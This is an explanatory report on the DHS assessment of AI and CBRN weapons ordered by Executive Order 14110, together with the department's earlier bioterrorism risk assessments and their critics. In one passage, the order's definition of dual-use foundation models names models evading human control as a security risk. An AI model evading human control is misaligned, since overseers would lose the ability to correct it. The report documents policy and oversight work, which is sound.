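# Executive Order 14110 and the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

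## What the order asked for and which office received the task

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to United States government agencies on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. It does not require a vote in Congress, but it must be based on powers that the Constitution or an existing law gives the president, and any later president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

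*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, runs to 36 pages and covers immigration, competition and civil rights as well as security. Section 4.4 gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to recommend to the President how the government should oversee models that could be misused this way. DHS responded with a 24-page document, called the 2024 report here. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that DHS finished it in late April 2024 and made it public on 21 June. This account of its contents draws on the order, the department's announcement, interviews with officials and press accounts that quote the report.

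Chemical weapons, such as nerve agents, poison their victims. Biological weapons use living organisms or their toxins. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons get their force from splitting or fusing atoms. Officials group all four as weapons of mass destruction because any of them could kill thousands of people in a single incident, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Sherman's (2024) testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

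### The instruction, phrase by phrase

Section 4.4(a)(i) sets out the DHS task, which was due within 180 days of 30 October 2023, or by Saturday, 27 April 2024.

The Secretary of Homeland Security led the assessment but had to consult the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science.

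The department's main task was to "evaluate the potential for AI to be misused" to help with the "development or production" of CBRN weapons. "Potential" is loose enough that an agency could evaluate it without estimating how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. "Development or production" points to making a weapon and leaves it unclear how far the department had to consider delivering one. The opening of section 4.4(a) does mention "use", however, and places "a particular focus on biological weapons".

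DHS also had to consider the benefits of AI and its use in countering the same threats. Where appropriate, this was to include results from work under section 8(b), the part of the order on health care.

Sub-clause (A) told DHS to consult experts in AI and in CBRN matters from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academia and "third-party model evaluators", the outside groups that test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The words "as appropriate" left DHS to decide which experts to call. The consultation was meant to evaluate the CBRN threats AI models could present and to find options for minimizing the risk of misuse. The order limited the evaluation to the purpose of guarding against those threats, presumably because a careful study of how a model could help someone build a weapon comes close to weapons research. Soon after the order came out, CSET, the Center for Security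 and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, asked whether the department would also hear from life scientists who do not specialize in weapons.

Sub-clause (B) describes the product, a report to the President on "the progress of these efforts". That is a modest phrase, closer to a status update than to a final verdict, but two firmer demands follow it. The report had to assess the types of AI model that may present CBRN risks to the United States. It also had to make recommendations for "regulating or overseeing" those models at four points:

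- training, when a developer builds the model from data;
- deployment, when the developer puts it into service;
- publication, which would include posting a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) for anyone to download;
- use, by whoever ends up with access.

The recommendations were to include requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails. The "or" in "regulating or overseeing" let DHS recommend something short of binding rules and still stay within the order's text.

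### Which models counted

Some companies had already promised a version of those safety evaluations. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments, which the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), also from the White House, lists the eight commitments. The first is to red-teaming, structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or produce harmful output. The companies agreed to use both their own staff and outsiders for this testing. The item does not mention nuclear weapons, but it commits the companies to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system could "lower barriers to entry" for someone who wanted a weapon.

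The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the document named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models they had to surpass. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. When Biden asked DHS three months later for advice on regulating or overseeing models, one open question was therefore whether to introduce such obligations.

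The idea of a lowered barrier also appears in the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which it learns to predict parts of its data from other parts without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

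The definition gives three examples of such tasks. The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons, and the other two are cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability.

This definition focuses on novices, which suggests measuring whether a person without training can get further towards a weapon with the model than without it. Help for experts fits the definition's example less well, as do the tools experts would be most likely to want. CSET divided the AI tools relevant to biology into chatbots, which a malicious person might use to gather information and make a plan, and biological design tools, which predict or design molecules and biological processes. AlphaFold, which predicts the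 shapes of proteins, is a biological design tool. CSET worried that someone could use design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a genetic sequence just enough to evade a screening list. But a design tool trained only on biological data would not meet the definition's "broad data" condition, and a small one would not meet the size condition either.

Other parts of the order made up for some of this. Section 4.2 required developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. Until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, the threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The instruction to DHS refers to "AI models" and types of them, with no minimum size, and does not use the defined term. A report that dealt only with large chatbots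 would therefore have covered less than Biden asked for.

### How section 4.4 divided the work

The same section gave several agencies assignments, most of which concerned biology. In the table, "synthesis screening" means that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who those customers are.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DHS, consulting the Department of Energy and OSTP | Evaluate the misuse of AI to make CBRN weapons, and report to the President | 27 April 2024 |
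| Department of Defense | Sign a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biosecurity | 27 February 2024 |
| OSTP | Establish a framework for synthesis screening | 27 April 2024 |
| Department of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Start work with industry on technical specifications and best practices for screening | 27 April 2024 |
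| Agencies that fund life-science research | Require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that follow the framework | 180 days after the framework |
| DHS | Develop a way to stress-test the screening, then report on results every year | 180 days after the framework |

The order's timetable made the assessment harder for DHS. The Academies' contract was due two months before the department's own report, but the order set no deadline for the study itself. Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could generate nuclear, biological or chemical threats. DHS's report to the President on what AI models could do was therefore due three months before the government's purpose-built tools for testing them. DHS would have to rely on the companies and outside evaluators for evidence about particular models.

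### The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office

Hendrix (2023) stressed in *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS* that the order gave DHS many other tasks. In a statement quoted by GovCIO in *White House Aims to Cut AI Risks to National Security*, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas listed critical infrastructure, global safety standards, theft of intellectual property and the immigration of AI specialists alongside weapons of mass destruction. He gave the weapons task to the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (the CWMD Office). Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led it, said on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that he turned to her staff because they were the department's subject-matter experts.

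DHS assembled the office in December 2017, and Congress established it in law a year later with the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018. As Sherman explained, it absorbed the functions of the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and the Office of Health Affairs. Its founding provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, made the assistant secretary the Secretary's principal adviser on weapons of mass destruction.

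Most of the office's work was practical. It had a budget of about $400 million, more than 230 employees and 400 contractors, according to Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023). It had given federal and local officers 56,000 personal radiation detectors. It also managed BioWatch, a network of roughly 600 air samplers that local authorities operate to detect a biological attack early, and trained police and firefighters to find radioactive material before anyone could use it. Callahan described this work as "left of boom", meaning before an attack. After one, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Department of Energy take over.

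The office knew CBRN weapons and already produced risk assessments on them for the department, but it had less experience with AI. *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan's (2024) testimony to a House subcommittee that March, mentioned early uses of AI in cargo screening, disease surveillance and detection equipment. Running a better detector takes different skills from judging how much a language model can teach a novice, so the office seems to have needed the outside experts listed in the order.

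The office was also due to close on 21 December 2023, under a clause in its founding law that ended it after five years. Biden signed the order 52 days before that date, and the AI report was due 128 days after it. Government Executive reported that in October 2023 DHS was holding jobs open elsewhere in the department for the office's staff. If Congress renewed the office after the deadline, the office would have to advertise the old jobs again to get its staff back.

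The House considered the *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Extension Act of 2023*, a bill to extend the office, on 11 December (Congressional Record, 2023). It passed a two-year extension that month, but the Senate had not done so by March 2024. Federal News Network reported that the office's authorization had expired in December. Callahan testified that 24 federal employees, about a tenth of the workforce, left between October and February, half of them in December. Together they had more than 300 years of experience.

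Callahan said in July 2024 that the office's termination "has been suspended", and confirmed that her staff had worked on the AI report while under threat of termination. She thought the finished report showed the office's value, but she was judging her own office's work, and the threat gave the office good reason to deliver on time and be noticed for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, the department's appropriations act for fiscal year 2026 later dismantled the office and moved its CBRN risk work to the Office of the Secretary.

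### Tests for the finished work

The wording of section 4.4(a)(i) yields seven questions to put to the result.

1. Did the President have a report by 27 April 2024?
2. Did DHS evaluate what AI models can do to help someone develop or produce CBRN weapons, with biological weapons foremost?
3. Did it consider how AI could help to counter those weapons?
4. Did it consult the Department of Energy and OSTP, and experts from AI companies, universities and outside evaluators?
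5. Did it identify which types of model may present the risk, including specialized biological ones?
6. Did it recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training, deployment, publication and use of those models?
7. Did the recommendations include requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails?

Dates and meetings are easy to check, but the evaluation of what models can do is much harder to judge because the order set no standard for it. The order did not require DHS to calculate a probability, estimate casualties, test any model with its own staff or publish anything. CSET's first question about the task was what framework the experts would use to judge the level of biological risk with and without AI tools. The order left that choice to DHS, which had been comparing the risks of terrorist weapons since its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006.

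## How Homeland Security assessed terrorism risk before AI

DHS began comparing CBRN threats because the government had to decide which drugs and vaccines to buy. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax, a lethal bacterium, to politicians and journalists. Many other agents could in principle kill on a large scale, and the government could not prepare equally for all of them. Members of Congress wanted DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to identify the highest-risk agents and plan around those.

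### The laws and the two kinds of assessment

The Project BioShield Act of 2004 split the job between DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to the Government Accountability Office's *National Preparedness* (2011), DHS must assess the threat from particular CBRN agents and decide which of them pose a "material threat" to the population, serious enough to affect national security. HHS then estimates how an attack with such an agent would affect public health and decides whether the country needs a drug, vaccine or other countermeasure. If no suitable countermeasure exists, the departments can jointly ask the White House to release money from a special reserve, according to *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, an archived government web page on the buying process.

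Three presidential directives added to DHS's assessment work. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10), from April 2004, called for a "continuous, formal process" of assessment to guide spending on biodefense. DHS delivered the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA) to the White House Homeland Security Council in January 2006 and had to update it every two years. HSPD-22 dealt with chemical defense. HSPD-18, from January 2007, required DHS to produce an integrated assessment of all CBRN threats and report its main findings to the President by 1 June 2008. Bennett (2008), the program's manager, described these requirements in *WMD Terrorism Risk Assessment in DHS Science & Technology*, a set of conference slides.

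DHS met the directives with terrorism risk assessments. Each one ranks many agents based on how likely terrorists are to attack with them, how vulnerable the country is to such an attack and what harm would follow. By June 2011 the department had issued seven, all classified.

| Terrorism risk assessment | What it covered | Editions by June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological (the BTRA) | 28 agents in the first edition | 2006, 2008, 2010 |
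| Chemical | 60 chemicals, screened from more than 10,000 | 2008, 2010 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 10 radioactive isotopes, and improvised nuclear devices of various designs | First edition planned for 2011 |
| Integrated | The results of the other three combined | 2008, 2011 |

In a material threat assessment, DHS assumes an attack with a single agent or a class of similar agents. Intelligence officials help define a plausible scenario with severe consequences, and DHS estimates how many people would receive what dose. HHS uses that estimate to calculate how many would fall ill, go to hospital or die. By 2011, DHS had written 17 of these assessments, and HHS had issued 19 reports on medical consequences.

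HHS objected when GAO called the material threat assessments risk assessments, because they don't estimate the probability that anyone would use the agent. DHS's own definition of risk, as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences, supports HHS's objection. Such an assessment can show that an attack would be terrible without showing that it is likely. The AI order's phrase "evaluate the potential" could cover assessments with or without an estimate of likelihood.

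The process was meant to start with the integrated assessment's ranking of agents. DHS would then model a scenario for each top-ranked agent, and HHS would use the results to decide what to buy. The ranking method could therefore affect whether the government bought a drug against a particular agent.

### How the 2006 assessment worked

The 2006 BTRA set the pattern for the others. DHS classified it, but a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed it for the department. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's 2008 report, explains how the assessment worked.

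The method, probabilistic risk assessment, came from nuclear power. Engineers used it in the 1970s to study reactor accidents, which are too rare for their frequency to be estimated from past cases. They listed the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimated the probability and damage of each, and added up the results. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization in Columbus, Ohio, was DHS's contractor for the BTRA. Richard Denning of Battelle told the committee in August 2006 that adapting the approach from reactors to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward". DHS (2008) attached his slides to its reply to the committee.

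Battelle laid out each possible attack as an event tree, a diagram of successive events in which every event has two or more possible outcomes. The tree had 17 stages. After a first stage for how often a group tries to attack, they ran through six phases:

- selection
- acquisition
- production and processing
- transport and storage
- attack
- response

Attackers made the choices at 12 of the stages, and at the other five the authorities had a chance to intercept or detect them. Each complete path through the tree was a scenario, and its probability was the product of the probabilities along the path. The risk from an agent was calculated by multiplying each scenario's probability by its consequence and adding up the results for all of that agent's scenarios.

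A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a group makes 0.02 attempts a year, or one every 50 years. It manages to produce the agent in one attempt out of ten, half of those attempts end in a successful release, and a release kills 1,000 people. Then:

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1 expected death a year.

With these numbers, a release happens about once in a thousand years, so in most years nobody dies. The one expected death per year is an average over that whole period.

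The real trees were far bigger. The 17 stages in theory allowed about a billion paths across the 28 agents, but Battelle analyzed each agent separately, and many paths ended early because production failed or the authorities stepped in. One agent's tree had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928.

DHS asked experts to estimate almost all of the probabilities because bioterrorist attacks are too rare for statistics to supply them. According to the National Academies committee, most of these experts worked at Battelle, although DHS said that intelligence analysts had supplied the judgments about what terrorists would do. A full tree for one agent could need more than 5,000 separate probabilities, many of them conditional on what had happened at earlier stages.

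The experts were also unsure of their numbers, and Battelle tried to reflect that uncertainty in the result. It entered each probability into the model as a range of possible values, some more plausible than others. A computer drew one value from every range, solved the tree, and did this 500 times for each agent. In the invented example, the experts might think that the chance of successful production is either 0.05 or 0.15 and have no idea which. About half of the 500 trees would then give 0.5 expected deaths a year and the other half 1.5. The average would still be 1, but the spread would show the experts' uncertainty.

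DHS reported each agent's average risk and the 5th and 95th percentiles. It then normalized these figures by dividing them by the total average risk of all 28 agents, so that the averages added up to 1. If there were only three agents, with 1, 3 and 6 expected deaths a year, the chart would show 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A reader could see that the third agent was six times as risky as the first, but not whether the total was ten deaths a year or ten thousand.

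### Attackers who choose

The committee objected mainly to how the BTRA treated terrorists. Terrorists can watch what the government does and change their plans, unlike a reactor valve, which fails or holds regardless of what its operators expect. The best-known reactor study of the 1970s is named after the engineer Norman Rasmussen, who wrote in 1976 that it assumed failures were random and that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) quoted him in criticizing the department.

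In the BTRA, every decision by an attacker was a random event whose probability the experts had estimated beforehand. The probability that terrorists would choose an agent therefore stayed the same even if scientists found that it was much deadlier than anyone had thought. The committee wanted analysts to work out what attackers would do from their aims and options, and to derive the probability of each choice from that analysis.

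Suppose, in the invented example, that the government stockpiles a vaccine that cuts the deaths from a release from 1,000 to 100. In an event tree with fixed probabilities, the risk falls from 1 expected death a year to 0.1. But if the group hears about the vaccine and switches to a second agent, just as hard to make and release, that would kill 600, the risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 600, or 0.6 expected deaths a year. The vaccine then prevents 0.4 expected deaths a year, less than half of the 0.9 calculated with fixed probabilities.

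The committee offered several ways to model an intelligent adversary in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the same report. Role-playing exercises, with people acting as the terrorists, could reveal weaknesses that planners had overlooked. A decision tree would keep much of the BTRA's structure but let the attackers take whichever branch promised the most damage. A more ambitious model had three moves. The government chooses a set of defenses *d*, the attackers see it and choose an attack *a*, and the government then responds with a measure *m* that its earlier choices have made possible. Each side does the best it can, so the expected damage is:

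min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigated(*d*, *a*, *m*)].

This model prepares the country for the worst attack that the terrorists could mount. The committee called that very conservative, and also good management.

DHS had seen a draft of the report in January 2008 and disagreed with much of it. In a point-by-point technical review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and thinking when they gave their probabilities, so the probabilities already accounted for the adversary's intelligence. It noted that Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had defended this possibility at a meeting in February 2007. DHS also criticized the alternatives. A model in which terrorists always pick the most damaging attack assumes that they know which attack that is, but even the US government could not always predict the consequences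 after a decade of sophisticated modeling. An attacker's choice depends on the damage the attacker expects, and DHS had no data on that.

The department also sought support by commissioning a technical note from Barry Ezell, an analyst and Army officer, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a center for research on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California. They argued that experts find relative judgments easier than absolute ones. For example, it may be hard to say how likely a radiological attack is in the next ten years, but many people would agree that it is more likely than a nuclear one. They accepted that attack probabilities shift when defenses change, and proposed that analysts estimate the probabilities under existing defenses and again when new defenses are introduced.

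Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees and related methods are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on them alone and wanted to add other approaches while keeping the probabilities. The poll is decent evidence that the committee went too far when it called probabilistic risk assessment "the wrong framework" in its draft. It is weak evidence for the BTRA itself, because the seven were not necessarily familiar with the BTRA and answered about the methods in general, according to the letter in DHS's attachments. Von Winterfeldt's center had also developed economic models that DHS planned to use. DHS remarked that the committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, had been presenting his own decision-tree model at conferences as the best solution.

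The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. An expert estimating a probability in 2006 can take a terrorist's cunning into account, and the estimate may be reasonable at the time, but it would not account for how terrorists respond to a vaccine the government buys in 2007. Ezell and von Winterfeldt proposed making a new estimate after each change, which would work for a few defenses but would be very laborious for comparing dozens. The fixed probabilities were better suited to ranking current threats than to choosing among defenses, and the government needed to do both.

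### A ranking without units

The National Academies committee objected almost as strongly to normalization, which divides each agent's risk by the total. It imagined the United States inventing a cheap, reliable detector for biological agents and teaching people to shelter when it sounds, which would cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. The numbers in the BTRA would not change. In the three-agent example, risks of 1, 3 and 6 would fall to 1/3, 1 and 2, but dividing by the new total would again give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The committee suspected that DHS had wanted to soften "the stark nature" of its estimates.

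The committee also complained that DHS had not disclosed the number it divided by, so outsiders could not check or reproduce any result. DHS answered that it had explained the procedure in briefings and in the BTRA itself, and that Pollock had helped its statisticians improve the procedure for the 2008 edition. These statements are compatible, because the committee knew how DHS had calculated the divisor, and described the calculation in its own chapter, but did not have the figure.

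DHS's better argument for normalization was that its customers wanted relative rankings. James Petro, who received the assessments at the Homeland Security Council, told the committee that he and his colleagues found such rankings useful. A senior DHS official said the department's own offices did too. DHS added that it could remove the normalization with the "push of a button".

A relative ranking may be enough to show where to start spending a fixed biodefense budget, but it does not help decide how large that budget should be. Before the 2008 edition came out, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, complained that DHS's work did not show how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other kinds of terrorism or with natural disease. It also thought that DHS put too much weight on severe scenarios and too little on what was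 known about terrorists' intentions and abilities. The integrated assessment addressed a small part of this criticism by putting biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons on one scale.

### Complexity and a wrong formula

The committee thought the model was far more elaborate than the knowledge behind it. Among other things, it criticized the use of 500 trees. If the goal is only to calculate the expected number of deaths, the average of each probability is enough, and the ranges don't change the answer. In the invented example, the experts who hesitated between 0.05 and 0.15 got the same result, 1 expected death a year, as an expert who said 0.1. The committee recommended asking experts for single probabilities and removing two of the 17 stages.

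DHS did not dispute that the tree would get simpler, but replied that its leaders could see from the ranges how uncertain the estimates were. Without the ranges, it said, officials would have taken a list from 1 to 28 as settled fact. DHS's position seems stronger, because the committee itself had urged it to make uncertainty clear to decision makers, and an official who sees that two agents' ranges overlap almost completely will be slower to fund one and neglect the other. DHS also said that solving the trees took only minutes of computer time, so simplifying them would have saved little.

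The committee found a mistake in the BTRA's mathematics. The BTRA allowed for terrorists who succeed once and attack again. If each further attack succeeds with probability *p* and the series ends at the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 0.9. For the same *p*, the formula printed in the BTRA report, 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)², gives about 1.25, and a corrected version that Battelle supplied in 2007 gives 91. The BTRA multiplied the deaths from a single attack by the expected number of attacks, so the committee warned of errors by a factor of about ten in either direction.

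DHS called the first formula a typographical error and admitted that the correction was also wrong, but said the mistake did not affect the published ranking. The formula modified the frequency of attacks, and a factor that applies equally to every agent cancels out when each risk is divided by the total. This division, called normalization, was the step the committee most wanted to remove. DHS said that even without it, the error would have changed the results only by a factor of one half.

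The committee also found that the model of how a disease spreads and how doctors respond was too complex for the available data. DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model, one from a briefing on plans for 2008. The 2006 edition had used that type of model only for the six contagious agents. DHS also complained that the reviewers had hardly mentioned its models of how agents disperse in air, food and water, although the BTRA report and an electronic appendix set out the mathematics.

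Alongside the BTRA, DHS used a simpler method that the committee barely discussed. DHS asked experts to score each agent against a list of criteria and to weight the criteria, then combined the scores. The results matched 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities from the event trees. DHS cited this match as support for the BTRA, but it also raises the question of how much the far more expensive method added. Nor does the match show that either set of results is right, since the experts may share the same mistaken beliefs about terrorists.

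### Whether to use it at all

The National Academies committee recommended that DHS not use the BTRA as a basis for decisions until it had corrected the deficiencies, and that it appoint independent senior advisers to oversee the corrections. The committee also urged the department to move from assessing risk to managing it, with a tool that officials could run quickly to see what a new vaccine or detector would achieve.

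DHS was surprised, because the same committee's interim report in early 2007 had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had received the full BTRA report only after the interim one came out. But according to DHS's security records, copies went to the chairman, another member and the Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006, months before the interim report. DHS appears to have been right about the timing, but it still accepted many of the recommendations. It had added indirect economic losses and harm to agriculture to the 2008 edition, and planned to explore other models of terrorists' decisions from fiscal year 2009.

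A second committee examined risk analysis across the whole department. Its 2010 National Research Council review called the response "incremental" and expressed "serious doubts" about the BTRA's usefulness and reliability. DHS still estimated fixed probabilities for the actions of intelligent adversaries, and the model was so complicated that only its developers at Battelle could run it. The committee did not know how anyone could validate it. In the same chapter, it judged DHS's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art because they had extensive data and their predictions were checked against real events. Predictions about bioterrorism are harder to check because there have been hardly any attacks.

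The reviewers also spoke to agencies that the assessments were meant to serve. HHS, which was supposed to buy medicines based on them, had declined to rely on the 2006 and 2008 BTRAs, a chemical assessment or the 2008 integrated assessment. It had received a document without the software or the main data. Its staff wanted, for example, to group all the attacks that would leave people needing help to breathe, because one kind of preparation might work against several agents, but they could not rearrange the results to do so. They also believed that DHS was asking the wrong questions for the next chemical assessment and would not change them. A DHS representative said that the Department of Defense, the Food and Drug Administration and the Homeland Security Council were satisfied with the department's work, but the reviewers did not think this resolved HHS's complaints.

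GAO found part of the explanation in 2011, when it examined how DHS and HHS worked together. DHS had no written procedures for involving other agencies in its CBRN assessments. HHS officials said they had seen the 2006 BTRA only as a finished draft, which DHS attributed to a lack of time. DHS had since set up working groups for the terrorism risk assessments, and these groups met every one to three months. For the 17 material threat assessments, it had used at least four processes. Most began with a conversation with HHS, some included one or two workshops, and one had neither. DHS officials admitted that the cooperation depended on personal relationships. HHS had refused to sign a formal agreement in 2008 because it wanted more say over the assumptions and data.

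DHS's own use of the assessments was also inconsistent. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that the department had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments. DHS had used them directly in two of the 12 plans it had developed for responding to a CBRN attack. Officials said seven other plans had used them as background but could not document this. The remaining three did not use them, and officials for two of these told GAO they had not known the assessments existed.

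GAO also looked at seven of the department's capabilities for detecting or responding to attacks. The risk assessments most clearly influenced BioWatch, the network of air samplers. DHS used the biological assessments to confirm that the system could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk.

### From 2011 to the executive order

In late 2012, DHS and HHS signed a plan that set out their roles in material threat assessments. DHS followed in October 2013 with a strategy for involving other agencies in the terrorism risk assessments. HHS signed the strategy in February 2014, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented.

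GAO had less success with its request for guidance on when DHS's own offices should consult the results. In April 2016 DHS officials told GAO that they had put the guidance on hold indefinitely and were working instead on a project called MONA (Mitigation Optimization and Net Assessment). Its staff had identified 102 DHS programs that could affect the risk of CBRN terrorism and were trying to estimate how much of the risk each could remove. The committee had asked for something close to this in 2008, but the work was still at an early stage.

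DHS continued the assessments at a slower pace. It had told GAO in 2011 that it would update them every four years instead of every two, and a new BTRA appeared in 2016. By then the BTRA was also used to guide research. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2017), the department's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, chose its research mainly from the gaps that the BTRA exposed. It gave priority to data that were very uncertain and had a large effect on the estimated consequences, and its results had been used to update the entries for eight agents since 2010. This may be the best argument for the elaborate model, since it can show which missing facts matter most even when its ranking is doubtful.

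In October 2019 the department's Science and Technology Directorate, which had produced the assessments from the start, merged several existing efforts into a program called Probabilistic Analysis for National Threats, Hazards and Risks (PANTHR), led by Lloyd Hough. AFCEA's *Planning for Surprise Permits DHS Pandemic Pivot*, a 2020 article, describes PANTHR's job as giving decision makers technical information on CBRN hazards, with a focus on deliberate attacks. Three months after the launch, PANTHR's scientists turned to the new coronavirus. They measured how long the virus survived in different conditions and kept a weekly digest of research for officials who were not scientists.

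By this time, DHS had itself listed some of the event-tree method's known limits. Bennett's 2008 slides list as potential criticisms that nobody can estimate the probabilities accurately and that the analysis may miss a "creative" new threat.

It is less clear who ran the assessments when Biden signed the order in October 2023. The Science and Technology Directorate was responsible for them in 2006, 2016 and, judging by PANTHR's name and purpose, 2020. By October 2023, the CWMD Office, which received the AI task, was also producing CBRN risk assessments. Public accounts do not explain how the two offices divided the work.

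## How the AI assessment was carried out

The CWMD Office assessed AI mainly by interviewing people. Most public information about the procedure comes from Callahan, the head of the office, who described it in three interviews after DHS had submitted the 2024 report. She had reason to present her staff's work favorably, but her accounts agree with each other and with what she told Congress during the assessment.

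### Interviews and drafts

On the Washington AI Network podcast, Callahan said that after Mayorkas gave her office the task, her staff talked to "every one of the major large language model developers", the companies that build systems like the one behind ChatGPT. They also talked to allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. She did not name the companies but said they had all signed the voluntary commitments of 2023.

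Callahan's staff learned that the companies handled dangerous chemistry and biology in different ways. Some had hired chemists and biologists, others relied on their usual safety and security teams, and some asked the government to look at their development work. Callahan said in FedScoop's *DHS official*, a May 2024 interview, that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how".

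According to MeriTalk, Mayorkas named the contributors in the 2024 report, and his list follows the order's almost word for word, from the Department of Energy to the outside evaluators. Georgia Tech, where Callahan spoke that September, also listed OSTP and think tanks. DHS therefore seems to have consulted every group Biden told it to, though the lists don't show how much each contributed.

They also only partly answer a question from CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, which was whether DHS would hear from life scientists who do not specialize in weapons. Callahan told FedScoop that her office had spoken to many academic organizations. When the reporter asked whether these organizations would accept tighter limits on access to specialized scientific databases, she declined to discuss the databases and said only that people "across the board" supported appropriate controls on sensitive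 data.

The office then circulated its findings among federal agencies "pretty extensively and repeatedly", in Callahan's words, to check that it had "the right lens". One participant was the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Department of Commerce that had just hired staff to work on chemical and biological threats.

Much of this circulation probably took place in the last weeks before the deadline. When Callahan testified to the House on 20 March 2024, she described the evaluation as still in progress. But in her written testimony she already warned that AI would make it easier to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", and Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the same phrase from the finished report. She also called some uses of AI against these weapons "fertile" ground for research, a word that Axios' *DHS* (2024)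 also quotes from the report. The office had evidently drafted some of its main judgments more than five weeks before the report was due.

### Why chemistry and biology came first

Biden had asked about all four kinds of weapon, particularly biological ones, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological threats.

The first reason for focusing on chemical and biological threats was how much AI models could already have learned about them. Callahan told FedScoop that chemical formulas and "bio-recipes" are fairly easy to find on the open internet, where AI developers collect their training data. Research on nuclear and radiological weapons is more often on closed networks or classified systems. In her interview with Nover, *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, she added that AI was also further along in helping chemists and biologists innovate.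 Nover asked whether the focus reflected which threats the country would face soonest rather than how severe they would be. Callahan replied that any weapon of mass destruction is a low-probability, high-impact threat, and that the chemical and biological uses of AI were "more mature".

The maturity of the technology is a better reason to start with chemistry and biology than the amount of public information. If a recipe is on the open web, a model may have learned it, but a person with a search engine can find it too, so the model may add little. A tool that designs new molecules, however, can produce something that no search would find.

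Callahan's second reason was that the Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats, so her office left nuclear and radiological questions to that department. This made sense because the department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but in May 2024 a department spokesperson told FedScoop that the work was still "ongoing", so Biden received the chemical and biological part of the answer first. It is also unclear whether the department was covering radiological weapons, because Callahan said it was, while the spokesperson mentioned only nuclear threats.

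The office considered present and near-term risks together. Callahan argued that the government should set standards before the danger arrived "instead of in five years". In the early 2000s, she had seen what happened without such standards while working with internet advertising companies that had agreed to voluntary privacy rules. The companies had no common baseline, so each interpreted the rules in its own way, which led to a "race to the bottom".

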